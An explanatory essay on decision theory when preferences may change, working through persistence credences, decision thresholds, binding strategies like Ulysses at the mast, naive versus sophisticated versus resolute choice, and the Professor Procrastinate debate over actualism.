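# Acting on the prediction that one's preferences will not change

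## The decision problem and the confidence it requires

Decision theory studies how an agent (anyone who has to choose) should act, given what they believe and want. The standard version treats wants as fixed. In real life they change, and many ordinary choices turn out well only if they don't change much. Suppose a woman who has spent three summers learning to sail is thinking of spending her savings on a boat. If she still loves sailing in ten years, the boat will have been worth the money. If by then she would rather be gardening, she will be paying to moor a boat she never uses. She could instead leave the money in the bank, which is a decent outcome whatever she comes to like.

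Philosophers call a degree of confidence, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, a *credence*. The sailor's decision depends on her *persistence credence*, p, which is her credence that the preferences behind the purchase will be the same in the later years. To use her estimate of p, she needs to know how high p has to be to justify the purchase.

### Learning something and wanting something else

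A person can stop wanting something without any change in her underlying wants. If the sailor reads that the harbour is about to close and drops the plan, she still wants time on the water but has learned that this boat is a poor way to get it. A *preference change* is a change in what an agent wants that does not come from new information about how to get what they already wanted. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff give an example of each case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste and then stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may well switch brands because of what she has learned. Someone who grows tired of her favourite mustard has learned nothing new about it, so her preference itself has changed.

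Some economists doubt that the mustard kind of change happens. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing, with only prices and incomes changing. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff report that economists then largely dropped the subject, and give four reasons to think that preferences do change. Explanations in which imitation, parents or habit change people's preferences have worked well. Behaviour shifts with blood sugar, hormones and age. Most people remember wanting different things as children. And ideas like self-restraint or refining one's taste make little sense if tastes never change. The bodily evidence looks the hardest to explain away, though the correlations are loose and people can often resist these influences. Memory is weaker evidence, because people looking back may not be able to tell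 whether their tastes or their beliefs changed.

Still, Stigler and Becker's strategy works well in some cases. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines that on Monday a friend offers to bring him ice cream on Friday. He likes lemon sorbet best on Mondays and dark chocolate best on Fridays. Obviously he should ask for the chocolate. On both days he wants the pleasure of eating something nice, and only the flavour that gives it to him changes.

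The same move is less convincing for Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters. She is choosing between the police and a job in conservation, and she expects police work to make her value conformity more and self-direction less than she does now. It's hard to name anything she wants throughout, except perhaps "to get whatever I endorse at the time", and what she endorses changes.

The dispute matters less to the sailor than it might seem. If sailing stops giving her pleasure, or if she stops caring about that sort of pleasure, the boat will sit idle. She needs to estimate how likely she is to keep using it.

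### Expected utility and the assumption of fixed preferences

The orthodox way to combine confidence with wants is *expected utility*. A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. To evaluate an act, the agent takes each way the world might turn out, multiplies the utility of doing the act in that world by their credence in that world supposing they do the act, and adds up the results:

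V(a) = Σ P(s, supposing a) × U(a and s), summed over the possible states s

A rational agent then picks an act with the highest total. Pettigrew gives the example of a learner driver with a test in four weeks, who has to weigh how much practising would raise their chance of passing against how much they dislike it.

The formula has a single U with no time index, so it treats preferences as fixed. This suits a theory of means and ends, which follows David Hume in holding that reason can criticise a person's route to a goal but not the goal itself. The theorist therefore takes the goals as given and asks whether the act serves them. Keeping goals fixed also imposes some discipline, because an economist who may invent a new taste whenever behaviour shifts can "explain" anything. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action similarly let preferences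 change only when beliefs do.

Changing preferences create two problems. First, the agent no longer knows whether to put today's utilities into the formula or those of their future self, who will live with the result. Second, the agent may no longer favor a plan they made earlier. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if the plan they judge best now is still the one they judge best when the time comes to carry it out. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff describe someone who would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but would also take two apples in 51 days over one apple in 50. After 50 days, this person prefers the single apple, even though they have learned nothing new about apples and only the date has got closer.

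Such reversals do not occur in the standard economic model, where an agent divides the value of a reward by (1 + r) for each day of delay and r is a fixed discount rate. Two apples are then always worth 2/(1 + r) times as much as one apple a day earlier, so the ranking never changes. The ranking can reverse if the agent instead divides by one plus twice the number of days. One apple now is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 0.67, so the agent prefers the one apple, but at 50 and 51 days the values are about 0.010 and 0.019, so the agent prefers the two. This is a form of *hyperbolic discounting*, which psychologists and behavioural economists proposed because people seem to choose that way. Chrisoula Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a costlier example, in which a worker always plans to save for retirement but prefers one more small treat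 first each time a contribution falls due.

Stable preferences don't guarantee that a plan survives, either. Andreou retells Warren Quinn's story of a man wired to a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up one more. Yet the top setting is agony, and he would much rather be at 0, so his preferences run in a circle. If he plans to stop at 20, he will want 21 when he gets there, even though his preferences haven't changed. Because p measures whether preferences last, an agent with circular preferences can have a p of 1 and still fail to do what they planned.

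### The decision threshold

In buying the boat, the sailor relies on her preferences not changing. Let buying it be worth G to her if they persist and L if they change, and let the safe act, leaving the money in the bank, be worth S. All three are *present utilities*, which measure how good each outcome is by the preferences she has when she chooses. G is greater than S, and S is greater than L, since otherwise she would have no problem to solve.

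Her credence that the preferences persist is p, so her credence that they change is 1 − p. Buying has the higher expected utility when

pG + (1 − p)L > S

Collecting the terms in p gives p(G − L) > S − L. Since G − L is positive she can divide by it:

p > p* = (S − L)/(G − L)

The *decision threshold* p* is the persistence credence at which buying and keeping her money are equally good. She should buy if her credence is above p* and keep her money if it is below.

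Suppose that G = 10 and S = 6. If she can resell the boat without much loss, an unwanted boat leaves her about as well off as before, so L = 0 and p* = 6/10 = 0.6. If she has to borrow for it and sign a long mooring contract that she can't get out of, an unwanted boat would make her miserable, say L = −30, and p* = 36/40 = 0.9. Now suppose that her persistence credence is 0.8. Buying the boat she can resell has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than S, so she should buy it. Buying the one she is stuck with has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, which is less than S, so she should refuse it, even though she is just as confident that her love of sailing will last.

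| Worth of an unwanted boat (L) | Decision threshold (p*) | Expected utility of buying at p = 0.8 | Better choice at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 8 | Buy |
| −10 | 0.80 | 6 | Either |
| −30 | 0.90 | 2 | Keep the money |
| −90 | 0.96 | −10 | Keep the money |

The same condition can be stated as odds. She should buy when p/(1 − p) is greater than (S − L)/(G − S), which is what she loses by buying if her tastes change, divided by what she gains by buying if they last. With the resaleable boat that is 6 against 4, so she needs odds of 3 to 2. With the long contract it is 36 against 4, or 9 to 1. A good safe option also raises the threshold, even when the worst outcome is not disastrous. If L is 0 but the bank is worth 9 instead of 6, the threshold is again 0.9.

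A bad L also makes errors in p matter more. An error of 0.1 in her persistence credence shifts the expected utility of the resaleable boat by 1, but with the long contract the shift is 4, which is the entire advantage of a well-loved boat over money in the bank. A rough guess about one's future tastes is therefore much less useful when the threshold is high because the downside is terrible.

The value of p* does not depend on the choice of utility scale, which is partly arbitrary. Pettigrew compares utility scales to temperature scales. A temperature of 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same two temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, so it is meaningless to call one twice as hot as the other. It is equally meaningless to call one outcome twice as good as another. Ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes, however, and p* is one difference divided by another. If we double every utility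 and add 1, the resaleable boat has G = 21, S = 13 and L = 1, so p* is 12/20, or 0.6 as before.

The value of the safe act can also depend on whether her preferences change. Hiring boats by the day instead may be worth 6 to her if she still loves sailing and only 3 if she doesn't. If S₁ and S₂ are these two values, the threshold becomes (S₂ − L)/((G − S₁) + (S₂ − L)). With L = 0, it falls from 0.6 to about 0.43, because hiring is also worth less if she stops loving sailing.

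### Being sure, and being sure enough

If asked whether she will still love sailing in ten years, the sailor will probably say she is reasonably sure that she will. A *belief threshold* is the credence an agent needs to count as believing a claim, or as being reasonably sure of it. There is no agreed figure, but suppose it is 0.75.

At a credence of 0.8 she is reasonably sure that her preferences will last, but she should still turn down the long contract, because that choice needs 0.9. At a credence of 0.65 she can't claim to be reasonably sure, but she should buy the resaleable boat anyway, since its expected value is 6.5 and the safe option's is 6. If the safe option is weak enough, she should rely even on preferences that she expects to lose. For example, if G = 10, S = 1 and L = 0, she breaks even at a credence of 0.1.

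Raising the belief threshold doesn't fix this. If it is set at 0.95, with G and S still at 10 and 6, any L worse than −70 pushes the decision threshold above it. For any level of confidence short of certainty, some loss is bad enough to require more.

A sensible person's standard for being "sure" may rise with the stakes, so that someone facing the long contract would stop calling herself sure at 0.8. But then she has to work out the stakes before she knows whether she is sure, and p* is guiding her choice. The practical danger is in moving from "I'm sure I'll still love it" to treating the matter as closed, which amounts to setting p to 1. The L term then drops out of the sum, leaving the boat worth 10 and the bank worth 6 whatever the terms of the mooring contract.

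### What the calculation takes for granted

It first assumes that present utilities settle the matter, which is often harmless. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay his pension scheme an extra £50 this month for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't then. Using present utilities works well here as long as he describes the outcome properly. His present desire is to enjoy himself, and being frightened on a rollercoaster at ninety is a poor outcome by that standard, so it is assigned L.

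Another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando, is harder. He can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities, and he knows that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money. The gift is good by his present utilities, whatever he later thinks of it, so L is above S and he should sign at any value of p. Someone who thinks the retired Fernando's preferences should also count will find this argument too hasty. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) makes this objection with the example of parenthood, arguing that a person who now prefers time with friends, and who would come to prefer time with their child, seems irrational if they consult only their current utilities.

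By contrast, Pettigrew describes a would-be novelist who badly wants to have written a book but expects to stop caring about it once it is done. Surely it would not be irrational for her to write it. The two examples support opposite conclusions, and some philosophers respond by weighing the utilities of an agent's different selves against each other.

The sailor's calculation also assumes that p is the same whichever act she picks. Pettigrew's formula uses credences that suppose the act has been performed, because an act can affect whether preferences last. Owning a boat might deepen her attachment to sailing. If buying would raise her credence that her preferences will persist from 0.8 to 0.92, the long contract has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 30 = 6.8, and she should sign after all. An act can also make preferences less likely to last. Pettigrew's Cheragh is deciding whether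 to write a novel that meets her present literary standards. If she acts on those standards and writes it, they will rise until the book falls short of them, and she will wish that she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are, and she will wish that she had.

Finally, the sailor treats whether she will take the boat out in ten years as something to predict, just like whether the harbour will silt up. But taking the boat out will be her choice, and theorists disagree about what she may assume: that she will follow today's plan (naive choice), that she will do whatever she then prefers (sophisticated choice), or that she can carry out the plan because she adopted it (resolute choice).

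Predicting one's own behavior can also get in the way of deciding. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* includes Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make them painfully ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, and they can keep it without drinking. By the afternoon, drinking would bring only the illness, so a person who foresees this will be confident that they won't drink. Presumably nobody can intend to do what they are confident they won't do, so they don't get the money. Their preferences stay the same throughout, and by those preferences they would be better off if they could count on themselves to drink the toxin.

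## Ulysses, the potential addict and planning for a predicted change

Unlike the sailor, who has to guess whether her tastes will change, Ulysses knows that his will. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns him that anyone who hears the Sirens sing will want only to stay and listen, and will die there. Ulysses wants to hear the song and get home, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When the singing starts, he begs, but the crew row on, and he gets both things he wanted.

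This is a case of *binding*, which means removing or penalising an option in advance so that one can't act on a changed preference. Ulysses could also have stayed safe by putting wax in his own ears, but then he wouldn't have heard the song. He couldn't sensibly have listened with his hands free and trusted himself to sail past.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, quoted Ulysses' orders to his crew and then asked a similar question about household spending. He asked whether a consumer who works out the best way to spread their money over the coming years will keep to the plan if everything happens as they expected. He concluded that they generally won't. If they decide in 1956 how to split spending between 1957 and 1958, they are sure to keep to that split only if, when 1957 arrives, they still give 1958 the same weight relative to 1957. The same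 has to hold for every pair of years, and Strotz showed that only the constant discount rate of the standard model guarantees it. He saw no reason to think people start out discounting this way, and supposed that most of us are born overvaluing whatever is near and that parents and social pressure train us out of it to varying degrees.

### The potential addict's two choices

The economist Peter Hammond reduced the problem to two steps in 1976. A potential addict first chooses whether to abstain from a drug or try it. If she tries it, she then chooses whether to stop or continue. At the outset she would most like to try it and stop, since she would get the experience without the addiction. Abstaining comes next, and continuing is much the worst. But once she has tried the drug she will prefer continuing to stopping. She knows all this about the drug beforehand, so the change isn't a matter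 of learning something. Suppose her present utilities are:

- abstain: 0
- try, then stop: 10
- try, then continue: −40

Of the three outcomes, a *naive* agent most prefers trying the drug and then stopping, so she takes it, intending to stop. At the second step she prefers to continue, so she does, and she gets −40, the outcome she at first most wanted to avoid.

A *sophisticated* agent first predicts what she will want once she has tried the drug. She sees that she will want to continue, so she rules out the plan of trying it and then stopping. The remaining options are trying and continuing (−40) or abstaining (0), so she abstains. Strotz called this "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow.

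A *resolute* agent, whom the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book, begins as the naive agent does, by taking the drug and planning to stop. At the second step she too would rather continue, but she stops because that was the plan, and she gets 10.

In Hammond's example the agent is certain to change. Real people are rarely so sure, and here the persistence credence p comes in. Suppose that she will stop if her original preferences survive the first dose and continue if they don't. Trying the drug is then worth

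10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

which beats abstaining when p is above 0.8, the threshold that the formula for p* also gives. The naive agent plans as if p were 1, so she values trying at 10. The sophisticated agent who is certain of the change sets p at 0 and values it at −40. For values in between, the sophisticated method is the same backward reasoning with an honest probability in it. At 0.7 trying is worth −5 and she should abstain. At 0.9 it is worth 5 and she should try it, even though she thinks there is one chance in ten that she will become an addict. (Anyone who finds that verdict alarming probably thinks that addiction is worse than −40.)

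### Half-knowing what is coming

Many people know they are prone to change their minds but give a coming preference change less weight than the evidence warrants. This is *partial naivety*. Suppose the evidence supports a p of 0.5 and the potential addict puts it at 0.85. She has allowed for some weakness, but she still calculates that trying the drug is worth 2.5 and takes it, when its true expected value is −15. If she had put p at 0.7, she would still have been too optimistic, but she would have abstained and the error would have done no harm. Partial self-knowledge therefore helps her only if it brings her estimate below the threshold at which trying the drug seems worthwhile.

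*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) describes a case with the same feature. Someone has to write a report, which will take 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday, when they would rather be out, or 2.25 on Saturday. (The paper uses letters; these numbers fit its conditions.) Because of present bias, any effort due today feels to them twice as large as it is.

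On Thursday, the naive agent compares an effort that feels like 2 for writing the report now with 1.5 for writing it on Friday, so they wait. On Friday the work feels like 3, compared with 2.25 for Saturday, so they wait again and write it on Saturday, with an effort of 2.25. The sophisticated agent has the same bias but foresees the second delay. They see Thursday's choice as one between 2 now and 2.25 on Saturday, so they write the report on Thursday. A third agent knows about the bias but thinks it multiplies today's effort by only 1.2. They predict that Friday's work will feel like 1.8, less than Saturday's 2.25, so they wait on Thursday and expect to write the report on Friday. When Friday's work feels like 3 instead, they wait again and write it on Saturday, with the same effort as the naive agent.

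Kleinberg and colleagues show that this can happen on a much larger scale. A sophisticated agent whose bias doubles present costs never incurs more than twice the minimum cost, however complicated the task. The costs of a naive agent, or of one who merely underestimates the bias, can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the report's cost kept rising by half each day, ten days of waiting would bring it to about 58. Agents who overestimate their bias do far better, because their cost never exceeds the minimum multiplied by the bias they think they have.

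That argument for erring on the side of self-distrust holds only for tasks where the agent is trying to keep costs down. When the agent is collecting rewards instead, the ranking reverses. The naive agent with a bias of two always gets at least half of the best possible total, while the sophisticated agent can end up with a tiny fraction of it. Someone who expects their later self to take a reward too soon has a reason to take one even sooner. Foresight can therefore make things worse for someone who has no means of controlling their later self. Sometimes foresight makes no difference, and *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated consumers with changing tastes choose the same spending plan.

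### What a rope is worth

Now let the potential addict bind herself. Before she tries the drug, she can pay a clinic to make sure that she gets one dose and no more. Let c be the cost of the arrangement, and let D be what she loses if the change comes while she is unbound. Here D is the gap between stopping and continuing, 10 − (−40) = 50. If she binds herself she gets 10 − c whatever happens to her preferences. If she doesn't, she can expect 10 − (1 − p)D. So binding is better when

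c < (1 − p)D

With c = 2 and D = 50, binding is worthwhile when p is below 0.96.

| Persistence credence (p) | Abstain | Try without binding | Try after binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −15 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.5 | 8 |

A credence of 0.9 was enough to justify trying the drug when there was no clinic, but it isn't enough to justify trying it unprotected now that the clinic is available, because she has a better option than relying on her confidence. Binding can therefore make sense even for people who don't expect to give in. Someone who is 95% sure of herself should still accept a loss of 2 to avoid a 5% chance of losing 50.

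When p is low, the formula overstates the value of binding. At p = 0.5 it allows her to pay up to 25, but paying 25 would leave her at −15, and she could have stayed at 0 by not taking the drug. The clinic only lets her have the experience safely, which is worth 10 to her. The most she should pay is therefore the smaller of (1 − p)D and G − S. Similarly, Ulysses could have used wax, so the ropes were worth no more to him than hearing the song.

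Strotz thought that people buy this kind of protection all the time. He listed insurance policies and Christmas Clubs, savings schemes whose poor returns are hard to justify otherwise, and admitted that he took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine although he could have used the interest. He called joining the army "perhaps the supreme device", with marriage as a possible exception. These examples are suggestive at best, since people also buy insurance for the cover it provides. Still, his account explains why people sometimes pay to have fewer options. It also implies that they will often regret the arrangement later, at least for a while, since people who would never want out have no need to bind themselves.

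Even a mild restriction can help. Kleinberg and colleagues find that removing a small, well-chosen fraction of a sophisticated agent's future options can greatly improve the worst case when the agent is collecting rewards.

### What binding gives up

Strotz asked why people don't bind themselves more often if binding is so useful. His answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will also pay to keep their options open.

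David Kreps gave that motive a mathematical form in 1979. He considered someone who chooses a menu today and an item from it later. If they don't yet know what they will want, they can value a menu by taking the best item on it under each possible future taste, weighting by probability, and adding up:

V(menu) = Σ P(s) × (the highest U(x, s) of any item x on the menu), summed over the possible tastes s

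Suppose a diner is equally likely to want chicken or fish tonight, and that a dish is worth 10 to them if they want it and 4 if they don't. A restaurant that serves only chicken is worth 7 to them. One that serves both is worth 10, so they should pay up to 3 more to go there. If menus are valued this way, adding an option never lowers a menu's value.

An extra option can be fatal for Ulysses. The diner is happy for their later self to pick whatever they then fancy, but Ulysses does not want his later self to have that freedom. Most real cases have elements of both, because the later self's preferences may have changed for the worse, but the later self may also have learned something. If a storm blows up while Ulysses is tied to the mast, he will want to come down and help, and he would have wanted the same before he heard the Sirens.

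This adds a term to the price of binding. Let r be the chance that something comes up which makes the lost option valuable by present preferences, and let F be the loss from not having it then. If we treat this as independent of the preference change, binding pays when

c + rF < (1 − p)D

With r = 0.1 and F = 20, losing flexibility raises the total loss from binding by 2, to 4. The credence above which she should stay unbound therefore falls from 0.96 to 0.92.

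Ideally, one would bind oneself against the predicted change in preferences but stay free to respond to new information. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Ulysses' crew have wax in their ears and orders to ignore his signals, so they would ignore a warning about rocks just as they ignore his pleading. A penalty is sometimes better than physical restraint. If the potential addict leaves a large deposit with a friend, who keeps it if she continues, she can still continue when she has a reason worth more to her than the deposit. However, a strong craving may also be worth more to her than the deposit.

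### A passing temptation and a lasting change

So far D has measured the loss by the agent's initial preferences. Whether that is fair to the later self depends a good deal on the kind of change. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who has worked all morning and at 1pm would like to spend five minutes on social media. They know that once they have logged on they will want to stay for thirty, and that when they log off at 1:31 they will wish they had stayed for five. At 1pm and at 1:31 they rank five minutes first, not logging on second and thirty minutes last. They rank thirty minutes first only between those times.

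The sophisticated choice is not to log on, which gets them their second-best outcome. If at 12:59 they install an app that cuts them off after five minutes, they get their favourite outcome minus the cost of the app. Hardly anyone would say that the app wrongs the person who wanted to keep scrolling. They favour the cutoff both when they install the app and when they look back on the afternoon, and their desire to keep scrolling lasts less than half an hour.

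Lasting changes are different. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a person values a life of contemplation when young and later comes to prefer a life of action. Suppose that at twenty they could irrevocably sign up for a contemplative life. By their utilities at twenty, leaving it would be a loss, so signing might come out best under the formula. But this change has no equivalent of 1:31, because at forty they want to leave, at sixty they still wish they could, and no later self is glad they signed. Binding a later self who has different ideals needs more justification than the formula provides. Pettigrew suspects that philosophers side so readily with the earlier preferences because their usual examples are short lapses tied to one situation, like sitting at a poker table. Economists tend to use similar examples. Shefrin (2025) notes that when they speak of changing utility functions, they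 typically mean people who procrastinate or abandon their plans about which risks to take.

Strotz thought that a person over time is a series of individuals, and that it makes little sense to ask what "the consumer" wants without saying when. He suggested trusting people's judgement about their own future as long as none of the dates in question is near. This helps with spending sprees, which come from the pull of the present. It doesn't help with the contemplative, because the person at twenty and the person at forty can both think calmly about the distant future and still disagree about it.

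Duration can't be all that matters, though. Hammond's addict may want the drug for the rest of her life, yet few people would conclude that her earlier self had no right to interfere. Perhaps this is because many addicts would rather not have their cravings, whereas the person of action at forty is content with their desires. If the addict were equally content, it would be harder to say why her earlier preferences should take priority.

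### The case for keeping to a plan

Ropes, clinics and apps cost something and aren't always available. Without them, the sophisticated addict abstains and gets 0, although the only obstacle to getting 10 is her own will. Is the theory that guides her defective, or is she just unlucky?

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that such results do not count against standard decision theory. One of their cases involves no preference change. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve in turn. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself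 to stop after some finite number, she would avoid expulsion. The three conclude that Eve is rational but has no way to bind herself. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham rejects the principle behind this defence. He points out that it would also unsettle several unrelated disputes in decision theory, and compares it to an older and, he thinks, equally unsuccessful attempt to excuse a theory's bad results by appeal to randomised choices.

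If Meacham is right, could a rational agent do without the rope? McClennen's argument for resolute choice starts from how the agent ranks the options in cases like the social media one. The sophisticated agent doesn't log on, while the resolute agent logs on for five minutes. The agent prefers five minutes to none at 1pm, at 1:31, and even at 1:05, when they would most like to stay for thirty. So resolve gives a better result than sophistication by the agent's preferences at every point. McClennen compares this to cooperation between people, with the agent's earlier and later selves as the parties to the bargain.

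Michael Bratman instead holds that people who make plans care about how they will later regard what they are doing now. If they would regret giving up a plan and be glad to have kept it, they have a reason to keep it even while they are tempted. The social media user meets both conditions. In the toxin puzzle, the view sensibly gives no such reason to drink the toxin, since someone who kept the million dollars without drinking it would have nothing to regret. The view also distinguishes temporary changes from lasting ones, because the person who leaves the contemplative life at forty won't later wish they had stayed.

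Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms in order to hold out against desires they expect to have. He grants that if they reconsider it while tempted, they will probably decide that giving in is best, so he thinks the reasonable course is not to reconsider. Holton asks less of the agent than McClennen does, because someone who never reconsiders doesn't have to act against a fresh judgement that they should stay online. But like the crew with wax in their ears, a person who refuses to reconsider may miss a good reason to change course.

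### Why obey an earlier self?

Strotz would have rejected resolute choice, since he wrote that keeping to a plan just because it once looked best is "not rational" if it isn't the best plan now. Pettigrew adds that a strict rule of resolute choice seems to forbid changing one's mind at all, because as soon as people could plan their whole lives, they would have to choose the plan they then liked best and follow it exactly, whatever they later came to care about. Bermúdez (2010) thinks that resolute choice rests on a confusion between two points of view. Resolve looks compelling when we assess the whole sequence of choices, but an agent partway through the sequence doesn't have that point of view, so it can't guide what they do.

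Thoma (2017), *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives the most thorough version of the objection. Thoma asks what standard the defenders of resolve use to measure success. If the standard is the agent's preferences, it changes during a temptation.

Thoma first considers David Gauthier's argument that we should judge ways of deliberating rather than single acts. Gauthier uses Hume's example of two farmers. Farmer B can help farmer A with his harvest now, and A can help B later. If A always does what he prefers at the time, he won't return the favour. B will foresee this and won't help, so both will harvest alone. They do better if A is the sort of person who keeps an assurance whenever keeping it leaves him better off than if he had never given it. Thoma replies that the farmers want the same things throughout, so there is a fixed standard by which keeping one's word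 is the better policy. The tempted agent has no such standard, since at 1:05 they think the best policy is one that lets them stay online for thirty minutes.

Gauthier also suggested that people should perhaps adopt a general policy of resisting temptation, since even while tempted they usually want to resist the same temptation tomorrow. But the policy a tempted agent likes best is to resist on every day except today, and the idea of pursuing one's ends efficiently does not rule out that exception.

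Thoma argues against McClennen that the comparison with cooperation fails whether the earlier and later selves are separate agents or one agent. If they are separate, the later self never agreed to anything. It is as if B had harvested half of A's field unasked while A took a break, and then demanded help in return. If they are one agent, that agent has changed their mind about what they want from the bargain, and A would hardly insist on helping B after B had decided he would rather work alone.

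Should we conclude that giving in is rational? Thoma prefers to drop the assumption that preferences set the standard. Preferences may be imperfect summaries of deeper desires, and someone in the grip of temptation may be briefly confused about what they want. In that case they should log off at 1:05 for the plainest of reasons, which is that it serves their own desires best. The elaborate arguments for resolve turn out to be unnecessary. (She allows one exception. If a person's deeper desires support both rankings equally well, a policy of sticking to one of them can save them from ending up with something worse by either, such as never logging on.)

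This seems right about scrolling, but it requires us to work out which preferences reflect what the agent really wants. The fact that a preference soon passes is some evidence against it, but not conclusive evidence. Thoma borrows an example from Chrisoula Andreou in which a woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, but asks for one during labour. Her preference at that point may well be a better guide to what she cares about than her earlier one, and it would be odd to accuse her of weakness.

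### Resolve and a poor record

If resolute choice is sometimes rational, the potential addict may hope to make it safe to try the drug by resolving firmly enough. But if her p is only 0.5, can she legitimately count on more than that?

Strictly, p is her credence that her preferences will last, and a resolution can help her even if they don't. Let q be her credence that she will stop although she would by then rather continue. Her chance of stopping is

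p + (1 − p)q

and she needs it to be above 0.8. With p at 0.5, q has to be more than 0.6. If Holton is right, refusing to reconsider may also stop the preference from shifting in the first place, which would raise p itself. Either way she needs grounds for the number she uses.

If she has made many resolutions of this sort and kept one in five, q is about 0.2 and her chance of stopping is 0.6, so she should abstain. She may say that she really means it this time, but that is evidence of success only to the extent that she felt this determined more often before the resolutions she kept than before those she broke. If she felt this way before 95% of the resolutions she kept and 90% of those she broke, her determination multiplies the odds of success by 0.95/0.90, which raises q only from 0.2 to about 0.21.

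Other things could move q a lot more. Suppose she had told a friend about 60% of the resolutions she kept and only 10% of those she broke. Telling a friend this time multiplies the odds by six and raises q to 0.6, which just reaches the break-even point. Even then she should ask why she kept more of the resolutions she told a friend about. Telling someone in order to improve her chances will help if she behaves better when someone is watching, but it won't do much if she only ever told people about resolutions she was going to keep anyway.

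So her resolve can justify some extra confidence that she will follow through, but only if she has evidence beyond the resolve itself. The arguments for resolute choice are about what she should do at the second step, and they would be just as good if she had never kept a resolution. But whether she should try the drug depends on what she will actually do at that step. If she tries it because she trusts her resolution, and then breaks the resolution, she makes the same two choices as the naive agent and ends up with the same −40.

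## Professor Procrastinate and the prediction of one's own choices

The potential addict decides whether to try the drug by predicting what she will do afterwards. Many philosophers find this suspicious. Her later behaviour will be up to her, so perhaps she should decide to behave well instead of calculating the odds that she will. They usually discuss a less dramatic case. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, imagine that an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He could write a better review than anyone else the editor could ask, and nothing would stop him from doing it. But if he accepts, he will probably keep putting it off until it is too late. If he declines, the editor will find someone slightly less suitable. Holly Smith had published an earlier version of the case in 1978.

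Let accepting and writing the review be worth 10, declining 5, and accepting and not writing it 0. The debate is mostly about what Professor Procrastinate morally ought to do, so these numbers measure how good each outcome is for everyone, not just for him. Let w be his credence that he will write the review if he accepts. Accepting then has an expected value of 10w, which is higher than the value of declining only when w is above 0.5.

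### Two ways of not writing a review

The number w differs from the persistence credence p because Procrastinate might fail in two ways. His preferences might change, so that by spring he no longer thinks the review is worth his weekends. Or he might still think he should write it but watch television every evening instead, which philosophers call weakness of will.

Suppose that he certainly won't write the review if he stops wanting to, and let f be his credence that he will write it if he still wants to. Then

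w = p × f

If p is 0.9 and f is 0.5, then w is 0.45 and accepting is worth 4.5. He should therefore decline, even though he is nearly sure his preferences will last. The sailor's calculations and the potential addict's first ones did not include f, on the assumption that each would act on her original preferences if she still had them.

He also needs different evidence for the two numbers. To estimate p, he can ask whether he usually stays interested in the books he agrees to review. To estimate f, he should look at the reviews he never stopped wanting to write and count how many he finished. His present enthusiasm is some evidence about p but, like the potential addict's determination, hardly any about f.

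The remedies differ too. If his problem is weakness, weekly calls from an editor will raise f, and he may well be grateful for them. If he no longer cares about the review, the same calls make him act on an earlier preference he no longer holds. It often isn't obvious which problem he has. Someone who prefers each evening to start tomorrow could be weak, or his preference could change every evening and change back by morning.

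### What he would do

In the usual version of the story, Procrastinate would certainly not write the review. *Actualists* think that what he would do after accepting helps determine whether he ought to accept. They conclude that he ought to decline, since accepting would lead to no review and declining would lead to a decent one by someone else. Portmore, in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, states the view with probabilities, because there may be no fact about exactly what would happen if someone did something they don't do. He compares the *prospects* of the two acts, which are the possible outcomes of each, with their probabilities. Here, that means checking whether w is above 0.5.

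The obvious objection is that this lets Procrastinate off too easily. A reliable colleague who received the same invitation would have to accept it and give up her weekends, while he escapes the obligation because he is lazy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) includes a much more disturbing example. A murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could choose to kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one today.

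Jackson and Pargetter reply that Procrastinate still fails in an obligation when he declines. If we compare only accepting with declining, he ought to decline. But he also ought to accept and then write the review, because that is the best whole course of action available to him.

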